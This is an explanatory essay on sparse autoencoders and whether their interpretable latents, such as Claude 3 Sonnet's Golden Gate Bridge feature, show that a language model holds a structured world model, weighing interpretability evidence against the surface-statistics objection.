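# Do sparse autoencoder features show that a language model has a structured model of the world?

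## Sparse autoencoders and the claim made from them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can name. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one such feature, out of about 34 million, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. Essentially all the text that activates this feature most strongly mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Other bridges and monuments activate it more weakly. Pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge also activate it, although the SAE was trained only on activity from text.

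Finding millions of units like this may mean that the model holds an organised internal picture of the world, with bridges and cities in it, and that the SAE exposes pieces of that picture. The units could instead track which words tend to occur together, or owe more to the SAE's training procedure than to the model, and in either case the model need not have such a picture.

A latent is one unit of an SAE, whatever it turns out to mean, and a feature is a direction in the model's internal activity that supposedly stands for a concept the model uses. Much of the literature calls every latent a "feature", although whether a given latent is one is part of the dispute.

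### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Inside a layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so the list at "Bridge" can reflect the earlier words "Golden Gate". A second step, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms each list separately. Both steps add their output to the list instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts each list into a probability for every possible next token. Initial training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit real text.

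An activation is the list of numbers the network holds at one layer while it processes one token. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers, each activation in the residual stream is a list of 4,096 numbers (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*). We can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Reading an activation entry by entry, which in the MLP means neuron by neuron, mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is usually called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is monosemantic.

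### Concepts as directions

If single entries do not correspond to concepts, combinations of entries might. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the version that most later work uses, in which each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

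The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen". This works less reliably than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one popular set of word vectors scored 75% on analogies of this kind but under 30% on a larger test.

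Lee and colleagues also separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak version, on which some are. The strong version is probably false. Their counterexamples include the days of the week, which GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent on a circle, and the numbers in two-digit addition, which several models represent on a spiral. Hardly any result could refute the weak version. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family". Work with SAEs needs an intermediate version, on which enough of what the model uses lies along single directions to make a list of directions useful.

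### Superposition

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a model that writes about a wide range of subjects presumably needs more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis proposes that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

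Arithmetic on the pentagon shows why rarity matters. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31, although the neighbour is absent. This false signal is called interference, and a cut-off at 0.35 removes it. If two features are present at once, with one corner between them, the absent feature in the middle reads 0.62, while the two real ones partly cancel and read 0.19 each. The cut-off then keeps the absent feature and removes both real ones. Superposition therefore works well only when few features are present together.

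Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows how the required dimension depends on the number of features, *m*, and the number present at once, *k*. If each feature's reading picks up less than ε/*k* from any other feature, then *k* of them together disturb a reading by less than ε. Random directions achieve this in a space whose dimension grows as *k*² log *m*, and the paper proves that no choice of directions needs far fewer dimensions. The required dimension therefore doubles when the total number of features is squared, and roughly quadruples when the number present at once doubles.

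That bound assumes that each feature is read with a weighted sum. A non-linear method can recover the features from a dimension of about *k* log(*m*/*k*). So a network could store features as directions that no weighted sum can read cleanly. "Linear representation" means both that features are stored as directions and that weighted sums can read them, and an SAE relies on both. These results show only that there is room for superposition, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy networks generalise to real ones.

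### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a large set, researchers might be able to recover that set from the activations alone. They run the language model on a lot of text, record the activations at one layer (Bricken and colleagues recorded 8 billion), and train the SAE to reconstruct each one.

The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes a value for every latent. For an activation **x**, latent *i* takes the value

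$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i)$$

which is a weighted sum of the entries of **x**, plus a constant, with ReLU turning any negative result into zero. There are many more latents than entries in **x**, and after training nearly all of them are at zero on any one token. The second half, the decoder, owns one direction **d**ᵢ per latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's value and adds everything up:

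$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the following loss small, on average over all the recorded activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes large latent values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ weights the second term relative to the first. Templeton and colleagues used this form. The penalty includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise lower it by shrinking a latent's value and lengthening its direction to match. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists more than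 a dozen variants.

A two-dimensional example uses three evenly spaced directions of length 1, **d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and **d**₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder weights are the same as the directions, every encoder constant is −0.1, the decoder constant is zero and λ = 0.1. For the activation (2, 0.1), the weighted sums are 2.0, −0.91 and −1.09. Adding the encoder constant and setting negative values to zero gives latent values of 1.9, 0 and 0. The decoder then returns (1.9, 0), which is fairly close to the activation even though only one of the three latents is active. The squared error is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.19, so the loss is 0.21.

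The input (0.5, 0.87) equals **d**₁ + **d**₂. Its weighted sums are 0.5, 0.5 and −1.0, and its latent values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0. The reconstruction is (0.2, 0.35), less than half as long as the input. The two directions point partly against each other, so each reduces the other's weighted sum.

The same point is also 2**d**₁ + 2**d**₂ + **d**₃. Both recipes rebuild it perfectly, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is 0.5 for this recipe and 0.2 for the earlier one. Whenever a dictionary has more directions than the activations have dimensions, the activations alone do not determine how to decompose them, and the decomposition depends on the preference for sparsity. Researchers bring that preference to the model as an assumption. It may well be a good one, but the latents are partly a product of it. The loss also does not measure meaning or the language model's output.

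### Measuring a dictionary

Papers on sparse autoencoders often report explained variance, which measures how well the autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations. It is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Templeton and colleagues reported at least 65% for their three autoencoders.

A high explained-variance figure can be badly misleading, because in the middle layers of many models a few enormous activation entries put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. If one direction carries 99.9% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it accurately, missing a third of the rest lowers the total by only about 0.03 percentage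 points. Qwen-2.5-7B is the extreme case, but the effect also appears in published SAEs. In Gemma Scope 2, Google's release for its Gemma 3 models, leaving out the dominant direction roughly doubles the unexplained share.

L0 is the average number of latents above zero on a token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and L0 was below 300 in each. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never became active over ten million tokens, so only about 12 million were live.

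Loss recovered measures how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Researchers make this replacement while the model is running and measure how much its next-token loss rises. They usually report the result on a scale where 100% means no increase and 0% means the same increase as setting the activation to zero. If the loss is 3.0 normally, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros, the SAE has recovered 96%.

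The auto-interpretability score is meant to measure whether a person can make sense of the latents, which none of these three numbers does. A language model reads passages on which a latent is strongly active and writes a short description of what they share. A second model uses the description to predict where the latent will be active in a set of passages, and the score is the accuracy of its predictions. Templeton and colleagues also used a variant in which Claude 3 Opus graded how well about a thousand passages per latent fitted the description.

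When the trigger is simple enough, researchers can check directly how closely a latent tracks it. Bricken and colleagues did this for a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% when the latent was barely active to 98% when it was highly active. They also looked for a single measure of a dictionary's overall quality but reported finding nothing satisfactory.

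### From one layer to open releases

Bricken and colleagues studied a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues studied a commercial model seven months later, and open releases of SAEs followed. Google DeepMind's 2024 release for its Gemma 2 models contained more than 400 SAEs and 30 million latents, according to VentureBeat's *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. The start-up Goodfire released SAEs for two of Meta's models, the larger with 70 billion parameters, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

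Sparse autoencoders find latents in models from more than one laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, up to 27 billion parameters, and required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. In May 2026 the Qwen Team released dictionaries for all layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. A month later *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) added dictionaries for the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3, using public training text. Anyone can now browse latents from many of these releases on the website Neuronpedia.

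### The inference and the objection

In *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, its May 2024 summary of the Claude 3 Sonnet work, Anthropic concluded that the features are likely "a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". It gave two reasons. First, latents respond to a concept in many forms. The bridge latent, for example, is active on mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Greek and Russian, and on photographs of it. Second, changing a latent changes the output to match. When researchers amplified the bridge latent, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic added that it had found only a small subset of the model's concepts, and that knowing the representations does not tell anyone how the model uses them.

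This claim is about individual latents, and it doesn't by itself show that the model has a structured model of the world. A model could have one latent for the bridge and another for San Francisco without any internal state representing the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. Anthropic went part of the way towards claiming such structure when it called the result a rough conceptual map and reported that latents for related subjects tend to lie close together.

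Seven months earlier, Bricken and colleagues at the same company had been more reserved. They asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They called their position agnostic, though they thought it suggestive that similar latents appeared in two models trained from different random starting points.

The opposing view is older than this use of SAEs. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form, meaning strings of text, cannot learn meaning, which they defined as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents behind them. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two English speakers on separate islands. The octopus is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to imitate one of the speakers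 in small talk, but it has never seen a coconut or a rope. When one speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2 and got a useless reply. Current models handle such questions easily, so GPT-2's failure no longer supports the argument, but Bender and Koller always meant it to hold in principle.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) went further in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, writing that text from a language model "is not grounded in communicative intent, any model of the world", or any picture of what the reader is thinking. On their account, the system stitches together linguistic forms according to how they combine in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". Bender (2024) put it more mildly in lecture slides, saying that a language model models the distribution of word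 forms in text, and that this distribution gives a clue to similarity of meaning.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This is a stronger reason to deny that a language model has communicative intent than to deny that it has a world model. It does not obviously bear on whether a network, in learning to predict text, develops internal states that mirror how some part of the world is arranged. We can only find that out by looking inside the network.

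The surface-statistics view is a serious objection when applied to latents, though. Passages about the Golden Gate Bridge have a distinctive vocabulary, so a network could predict words better by tracking whether it is in such a passage, and turning that signal up would make bridge-related words more likely. Both of Anthropic's premises could then be true of a system that had only learned which words go together. The photographs and the many languages make the simplest version of this explanation harder to believe, since a Greek sentence and a photograph share no words. But they don't rule out a version in which the network has learned that all these things appear in similar contexts.

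Bricken and colleagues also conceded that an SAE's latents "could in theory represent structure in the training data alone", with no role in the network's computation. To address this, they removed the Arabic-script latent during a run, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. Because the SAE wasn't trained on the model's predictions, this is good evidence that the latent matters to the network. It is not evidence of a world model, because a latent can respond cleanly to Arabic script and affect the model's predictions while tracking only the surface of the text.

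## What would have to be true for features to show a world model

A world model consists of internal states that correspond to the states and relations of some domain, such as cities and the distances between them, and that the network uses to produce its output. Getting from interpretable latents to a world model takes five steps:

1. The latents respond to concepts.
2. They do so because of what the model learned, and neither the text alone nor the SAE's training would have given the same result.
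3. The latents match variables that the model itself computes with.
4. Relations among those variables mirror relations in the world.
5. The model uses that structure to produce its output.

### How each step can hold while the next fails

The word "bridge" usually has its own token, so even a network with random weights gives it a distinctive list of numbers. An SAE trained on such lists could find a latent that responds only to "bridge". Step 1 would then hold, but step 2 would fail because the network has learned nothing.

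A feature can reflect something the model learned without matching a variable the model uses. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and a model might work out what comes three days after Friday by moving around it. An SAE could cover that circle with seven latents, one per day. Each latent would respond to a single concept, and the circle would be a product of training, but the model would be computing with an angle and would have no separate "Friday" variable. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, consider a similar objection about climate simulations. A classifier designed to detect jet streams can find them in a simulation's state, but the simulation may have no variable for them, and nobody would say that it understands them.

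A model can also compute with the right variables without arranging them in any way that reflects the world. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of an ordinary board-game program, which might store one square at memory address 1000 and the neighbouring square at address 5000. The program uses both values, but the addresses don't reflect that the squares are neighbours. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, calls such representations nominal and gives some ways of turning text into tokens as an example.

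The program's rules for finding neighbours still contain the information about which squares are adjacent. So step 4 should cover more than which latents lie close together. Beckmann and Queloz describe how an MLP could store the location of the Golden Gate Bridge in weights that turn the direction for the bridge into an output with a large component along a direction for "in San Francisco". The two directions could be at any angle to each other. A dictionary for a single layer lists directions but not the weights that connect them, so it could miss this relation completely.

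Finally, a network can contain a well-structured model without using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, imagine an internal state with two parts, where the first contains a world model and the rest of the network takes input only from the second. They think this could easily mislead researchers in practice. When activations have thousands of entries, some linear function of them will probably pick out some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses it.

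Anthropic's evidence for Claude 3 Sonnet covers these steps unevenly. The bridge latent responds to many languages and to photographs, which supports step 1 and makes step 2 more plausible. Amplifying the latent bears on step 3. Latents for related subjects lie close together, which bears on step 4, but closeness alone doesn't establish that the model uses it.

### A definition in terms of maps

Li and colleagues wanted a definition of "world model" that an experiment could test. They treat the network as a function from data *X* to output *Y*. The data come from a world *W* through an observation function α, such as a camera or people writing things down. A chosen internal layer, with states *Z*, splits the network into *f*₁, from *X* to *Z*, and *f*₂, from *Z* to *Y*.

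A world model *M* is a simplified description of the world. There have to be two ways of arriving at it. One function, φ₁, gives the description directly from the world, and another, *g*, reads it off the internal state. The network contains the world model if the two agree:

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The right-hand side of the equation, read from right to left, describes observing the world, running the first half of the network and reading off the result. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and Li and colleagues allow for that.

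Both φ₁ and *g* must be simple. Otherwise, anyone could pick an arbitrary *g*, define φ₁ as its output, and claim to have found a world model. A complicated *g* might also do the interesting computation itself instead of reading the result from the model's activations. Researchers usually choose a linear *g*, called a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained with labels to read a property from activations. For an SAE, the natural choice of *g* is the value of one latent.

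Their worked example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted a review's sentiment as well as the best systems of the time.

| Part of the definition | In the sentiment example |
|---|---|
| World, *W* | The reviewers, with their emotions |
| Observation, α | Writing and collecting the reviews |
| Data, *X* | The text of a review |
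| Internal state, *Z* | The activations of the neurons |
| World model, *M* | The writer's sentiment |
| Direct description, φ₁ | A human labeller's judgement |
| Reading, *g* | The value of the one neuron |
| Output, *Y* | The next character |

If a customer hates a blender, φ₁ gives "negative". When the customer writes an angry review and the network processes it, the neuron takes a low value, which matches "negative". If the two results agree for most reviews, the network contains a model of the writer's sentiment.

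The labellers in this example never meet the customer and judge sentiment from the same text that the network receives. The experiment therefore compares the neuron with the text's sentiment and only assumes that the writer shares it, a gap that matters for the whole dispute. If a paid reviewer felt nothing and wrote "wonderful", the assumption would be false, and the neuron would presumably follow the text. Li and colleagues acknowledge that φ₁ is hard to make rigorous when the world is not a mathematical object.

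### Learned, emergent, causal, complete, local

The basic definition lets in some trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions.

A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read it directly from the data. In the sentiment example, *g* reads one coordinate, and no single character of a review reveals its sentiment, so the neuron easily meets this condition. The result would be less impressive if the comparison allowed weighted sums of word counts, since counting words like "great" and "terrible" predicts sentiment fairly well. Whether a world model counts as learned therefore depends on which functions we call equally simple. When the data and the internal state differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest replacing *f*₁ with a random function as a control. If a simple function can recover the same information from the random function's output, the trained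 half of the network has added little.

Li and colleagues point out that tables of word co-occurrence already contain a rough linear model of some social and geographic facts. They conclude that finding latitudes in a language model's activations isn't enough to show a learned world model. This is a stricter use of "learned" than the everyday one. A language model's input is a passage of text, not a table of counts from the whole internet, so a network that had only absorbed those counts would still have learned something in the ordinary sense, though not necessarily anything beyond the statistics of text.

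A world model is *emergent* if no simple function could recover it from the output either. A network trained to report sentiment will represent sentiment somewhere. But Radford's network only had to produce the next character, so its sentiment neuron was not a trivial consequence of the task.

Neither condition requires the second half of the network to use the model. For that, Li and colleagues pick out some aspect *A* of the output, with a function *h* that measures it. The world model is *causal* if there is a function φ₂ that predicts this aspect from *M*:

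$$h \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

In the sentiment example, *A* is the sentiment of the text the network goes on to write, as judged by people. The network wrote negative reviews when Radford and colleagues fixed the neuron at zero, and positive reviews when they fixed it at one. Later studies cast doubt on how much the neuron contributes to prediction, though Li and colleagues consider the results of those studies unclear.

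A *causally complete* world model determines the entire output, so that φ₂ ∘ *g* = *f*₂. The sentiment neuron is far from meeting this condition, because knowing that a review is positive barely helps predict its next letter. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT, but they think it may be possible to find one in networks trained on small artificial tasks.

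The last condition, *local*, is a concession, since a local world model works for only part of the world. Li and colleagues have in mind a language model that tracked the results of actions in the small domain on which researchers had tuned it, with no evidence that it did so elsewhere. They speculate that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

A single number can be a world model under this definition. The sentiment neuron qualifies, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent might too, if *M* is the answer to "Is this text about the Golden Gate Bridge?". The definition includes tests for whether a model is trivial and whether the network uses it, but it doesn't require relations among parts (step 4). To claim a *structured* world model, a researcher must choose an *M* with parts and relations, such as a map or a game board, and test the relations as well.

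### Structural correspondence and exploitation

Philosophers have worked on that missing requirement for decades, mostly with brains and maps in mind. A structural correspondence is a way of assigning internal states to things in the world so that a relation among the states matches a relation among the things. If *s* assigns a thing to each state, then for every pair of states *a* and *b*:

$$V(a,b) \iff H(s(a),\, s(b))$$

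On a road map, *V* could be "within 5 centimetres of" and *H* "within 50 kilometres of".

Correspondences like this are very easy to construct. We could take any three latents, name them Seattle, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and list the pairs in which the first city is north of the second. That list is a relation on the latents, and it matches "north of" perfectly, whatever the latents do. Shea (2014) therefore argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* that a correspondence helps determine what a system represents only if the system uses it.

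*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's account to language models and divides "use" into two requirements. The first is that processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Any slight differences in colour between neurons would fail this requirement, even if someone could match them to some relation in the world, because nothing in a brain responds to the colour of its neurons.

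Williams's best example of sensitivity in a language model comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who studied how models answer questions about capital cities. At certain layers, the model adds a particular vector to its current state, and the likely answer changes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added that vector in other contexts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Still, one operation that takes many countries to their capitals is evidence about a relation, whereas amplifying a single latent shows only that later layers respond to that latent.

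Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal relation matches the relation in the world. For example, distances in a frog's neural activity might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain is sensitive to those internal distances, that match doesn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

For language models, it is unclear what counts as success under this requirement. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland but right about what people will write. Williams defines success by what the model's training rewarded. Initial training rewards probable text, which makes "Warsaw" a success, but later training on human ratings can reward true answers, which would make it a failure. Two models with the same internal mechanism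 could therefore be doing different tasks because they were trained differently. That may be acceptable in a theory of what internal states are about, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know how the mechanism works.

Training on text doesn't settle which structure the model uses, either. As Williams notes, a network trained only to predict tokens could still work out the true capital on its way to the probable word. It could equally rely on a match between its internal states and the way people use words. Because word use partly mirrors the world, those states would then mirror the world as a side effect. The correspondence in step 4 would be real, but the model's success would depend on the match with word use instead. The structure of word use differs from that of the world in places. For example, "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra".

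Artiga (2026) uses the term structuralism for the view that using a structural correspondence is what makes something a clear case of representation rather than a mere detector. By that standard, most of what researchers report about individual latents, including the bridge latent, is evidence of detectors.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz reach a more favorable verdict, partly because they divide understanding into three tiers and don't require all three at once. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping connections.

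In *conceptual understanding*, the model connects different appearances of one thing. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge latent. They don't regard its selective response to the bridge as sufficient, since a latent can correlate with the bridge without representing it. They therefore also cite the experiment in which amplifying the latent made Claude describe itself as the bridge, and they take this to show that the system actively exploits the latent. That seems premature by Williams's standard, which requires that an exploited latent help the model succeed. The experiment shows that the latent has effects, but researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, and the model gave a false answer about itself.

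*State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco. It can be static, when training fixes the connection, or dynamic, when the model updates its internal state as a situation changes. This tier comes closest to a structured world model, but individual latents can't show that a model has it.

*Principled understanding* replaces many facts with a rule that generates them. Beckmann and Queloz's example is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, where the sum wraps around to zero at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues inspected the network and found that it had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add numbers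 by combining rotations. A table of memorised sums would have given the same answers on the training examples, so only the accuracy on new sums and the inspection show that the network learned a rule.

### Statistics and world models can coexist

Evidence for "surface statistics" is not strong evidence against a "world model", or vice versa, because people write about the world and the statistics of their writing reflect a lot of its structure. For example, counts of which place names occur together can yield something like a map. Beckmann and Queloz argue on the sceptic's behalf that any system that predicts text efficiently needs hidden variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Sceptics and proponents of world models should therefore both expect to find a latent that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge, and finding one does little to decide between them.

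A language model can also use a world model to predict statistically likely text. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the correct capital and then change it to a plausible wrong answer. The output would be false but statistically appropriate, and the model would have used its world model to produce it.

Most importantly, one network can contain both general and very shallow mechanisms running in parallel. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix." In one of their examples, researchers found a mechanism that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to content can override it. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being edible fruits.

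In another study from their survey, Merullo and colleagues sorted a model's weights by whether small changes to them do damage across many inputs or only a few. Removing the weights that matter for few inputs suppressed word-for-word recitation of training text and factual answers from memory, but left logical reasoning largely intact. This fits the idea of a mixture but is a slight problem for the three tiers, because Beckmann and Queloz count the recall of facts as a form of state-of-the-world understanding, and in this experiment it behaved more like recitation.

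If language models combine a world model with shortcuts, it makes sense to ask how much of a given behaviour depends on states that represent the world. When their equations hold only approximately, Li and colleagues treat the result as evidence of a world model that explains part of what the network does, with shortcuts explaining the rest.

### Looking inside or judging by behaviour

All the definitions so far concern what happens inside a network. Vafa and colleagues (2024) instead used behaviour, which can be tested without knowing how the network works. They trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan and checked whether their outputs fitted a single coherent street map. One of their tests takes two partial routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A network that tracks its current location should allow the same continuations after both.

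Li and colleagues reject behaviour as the criterion. Their counterexample is a program that looks up the correct state of a tic-tac-toe board in a table of every possible sequence of moves. It never makes a mistake, but it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. The two kinds of definition can also disagree when a network fails the behavioural tests. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) showed that one of the taxi models that fail these tests contains a faithful street map and uses it.

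The lookup table objection is weaker for language than for tic-tac-toe. Nobody could store a reply to every possible passage of text, so a model that does well on enough truly new passages must be using a more compact method. Its good performance is therefore evidence of internal structure, but doesn't identify which structure, and a large collection of shortcuts might still explain it.

Sparse autoencoders provide evidence about a model's internals, so it makes sense to judge that evidence by an internal definition. Someone who plans to follow directions a model gives should want the behavioural tests as well, because a correct map is of little help if the model fails to track its position on that map. Yildirim and Paul, whose definition Williams quotes, require a world model both to preserve the structure of the real world and to enable accurate planning and successful action in it.

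## What makes a feature active: meaning or particular words

Researchers usually label a latent by reading the passages where it is most active. If every passage mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, they label it "Golden Gate Bridge". But passages that share a subject also share words, and two much simpler devices would be active on many of the same passages.

A *word detector* is active on certain tokens, whatever surrounds them. A *word counter* gives every word a score, adds up the scores over the passage so far, and is active when the total is high. A word counter for the bridge might give high scores to "Golden", "Francisco" and "suspension", so it could be active even on the word "it" after those words. Neither device represents a bridge, and a network could use either one to predict text. We should therefore check whether either device would also have produced any result about what activates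 a latent.

### Languages, pictures and code

The best evidence for abstraction still comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, all on the model's middle layer, where they expected to find abstract concepts.

One test of the bridge latent gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, with any English in parentheses removed. On every sentence, the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary. The Greek sentence spells "Golden Gate" phonetically in Greek letters and the Russian one translates the name, so a detector of English tokens would have missed both. A word counter could have detected them if it also had scores for the Greek and Russian words, but then we would need to explain why the model had grouped those words together.

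The pictures are better evidence, because a latent that responded only to particular words would not be active on them. Among the latents active on a picture of the bridge but not on a picture of Taylor Swift, the bridge latent ranked first. The SAE's training data included no activations from images, so its training can't have created the link between picture and text. The model must already have represented the two in similar directions.

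A latent for errors in code passed several checks of this kind. It was active on a misspelled variable name ("rihgt") in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. It also responded to division by zero, which involves no unusual word. Some of the examples that activate it most strongly are weaker evidence, because they contain names like "thisFunctionCrashes" and "notAValidPythonModule", which a word detector could pick up.

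Other latents are active both on examples of a flaw and on discussions of it. One latent for unsafe code is active on vulnerable programs, on prose about vulnerabilities and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. Another is active on discussions of software backdoors and on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside.

A latent for addition is the hardest case for either simple device. It is active on the function name "bar" when the program defines "bar" as adding two numbers, and inactive when the program defines it as multiplying them. A word detector would respond the same way to both programs. A word counter could tell them apart if it gave the plus sign a high score. But the latent is also active when "bar" calls another function that does the adding. If a program contains both an addition and a multiplication, counting symbols won't show which one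 "bar" performs.

Templeton and colleagues looked for sophisticated latents and did not present them as typical. The same dictionaries contain latents that seem to simply detect words. In the sentence "I want to be alone right now", one of the most active latents responds to the word "alone" and another to "be" in phrases like "want to be". The five most active latents on the last word of "The Golden Gate Bridge" include the one for the landmark, one for the word "bridge" in many languages and one for phrases containing "Golden Gate". Abstract latents and latents for words are often active on the same token, and we can't tell from a few good examples how common each kind is.

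### Specificity and sensitivity

A latent is *specific* if its concept is present whenever the latent is active, and *sensitive* if the latent is active whenever its concept is present. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 passages about the bridge, and a latent is active on 100 of them and on nothing else. It is perfectly specific, but it misses 90% of the passages about the bridge, and reading only the 100 passages where it is active will not reveal this.

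Most published evidence concerns specificity. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade how well examples for four latents with simple interpretations fitted the latents' written descriptions. The strongest examples all fitted well, and the fit got worse as activation fell. For instance, a latent for transport infrastructure was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. The researchers could not say whether weak activation reflects uncertainty in the model, an only loosely related idea, or interference between overlapping directions.

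Specificity scores of this kind depend on the written description as well as on the latent. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested latents without descriptions. They read sets of five short passages, four that activated a latent and one that didn't, and tried to pick the one that didn't. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Over 105 latents from the small model SmolLM2 135M, they averaged 64%, and 78% when the four passages came from the latent's strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the latents and below 30% for one in seven.

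Most of these latents therefore respond to something that people can recognise. But a latent that only detects a particular word would also do extremely well on this test, because the active tokens were highlighted in the passages. If four passages have "alone" highlighted and the fifth has "wheat", a person can pick out the fifth without knowing what any of the passages is about.

Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires passages that contain the concept but were chosen without looking at the latent. Templeton and colleagues said they had struggled with this and offered the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) later found a method that works for thousands of latents. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a latent and had it write ten more like them, again without a description.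 A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

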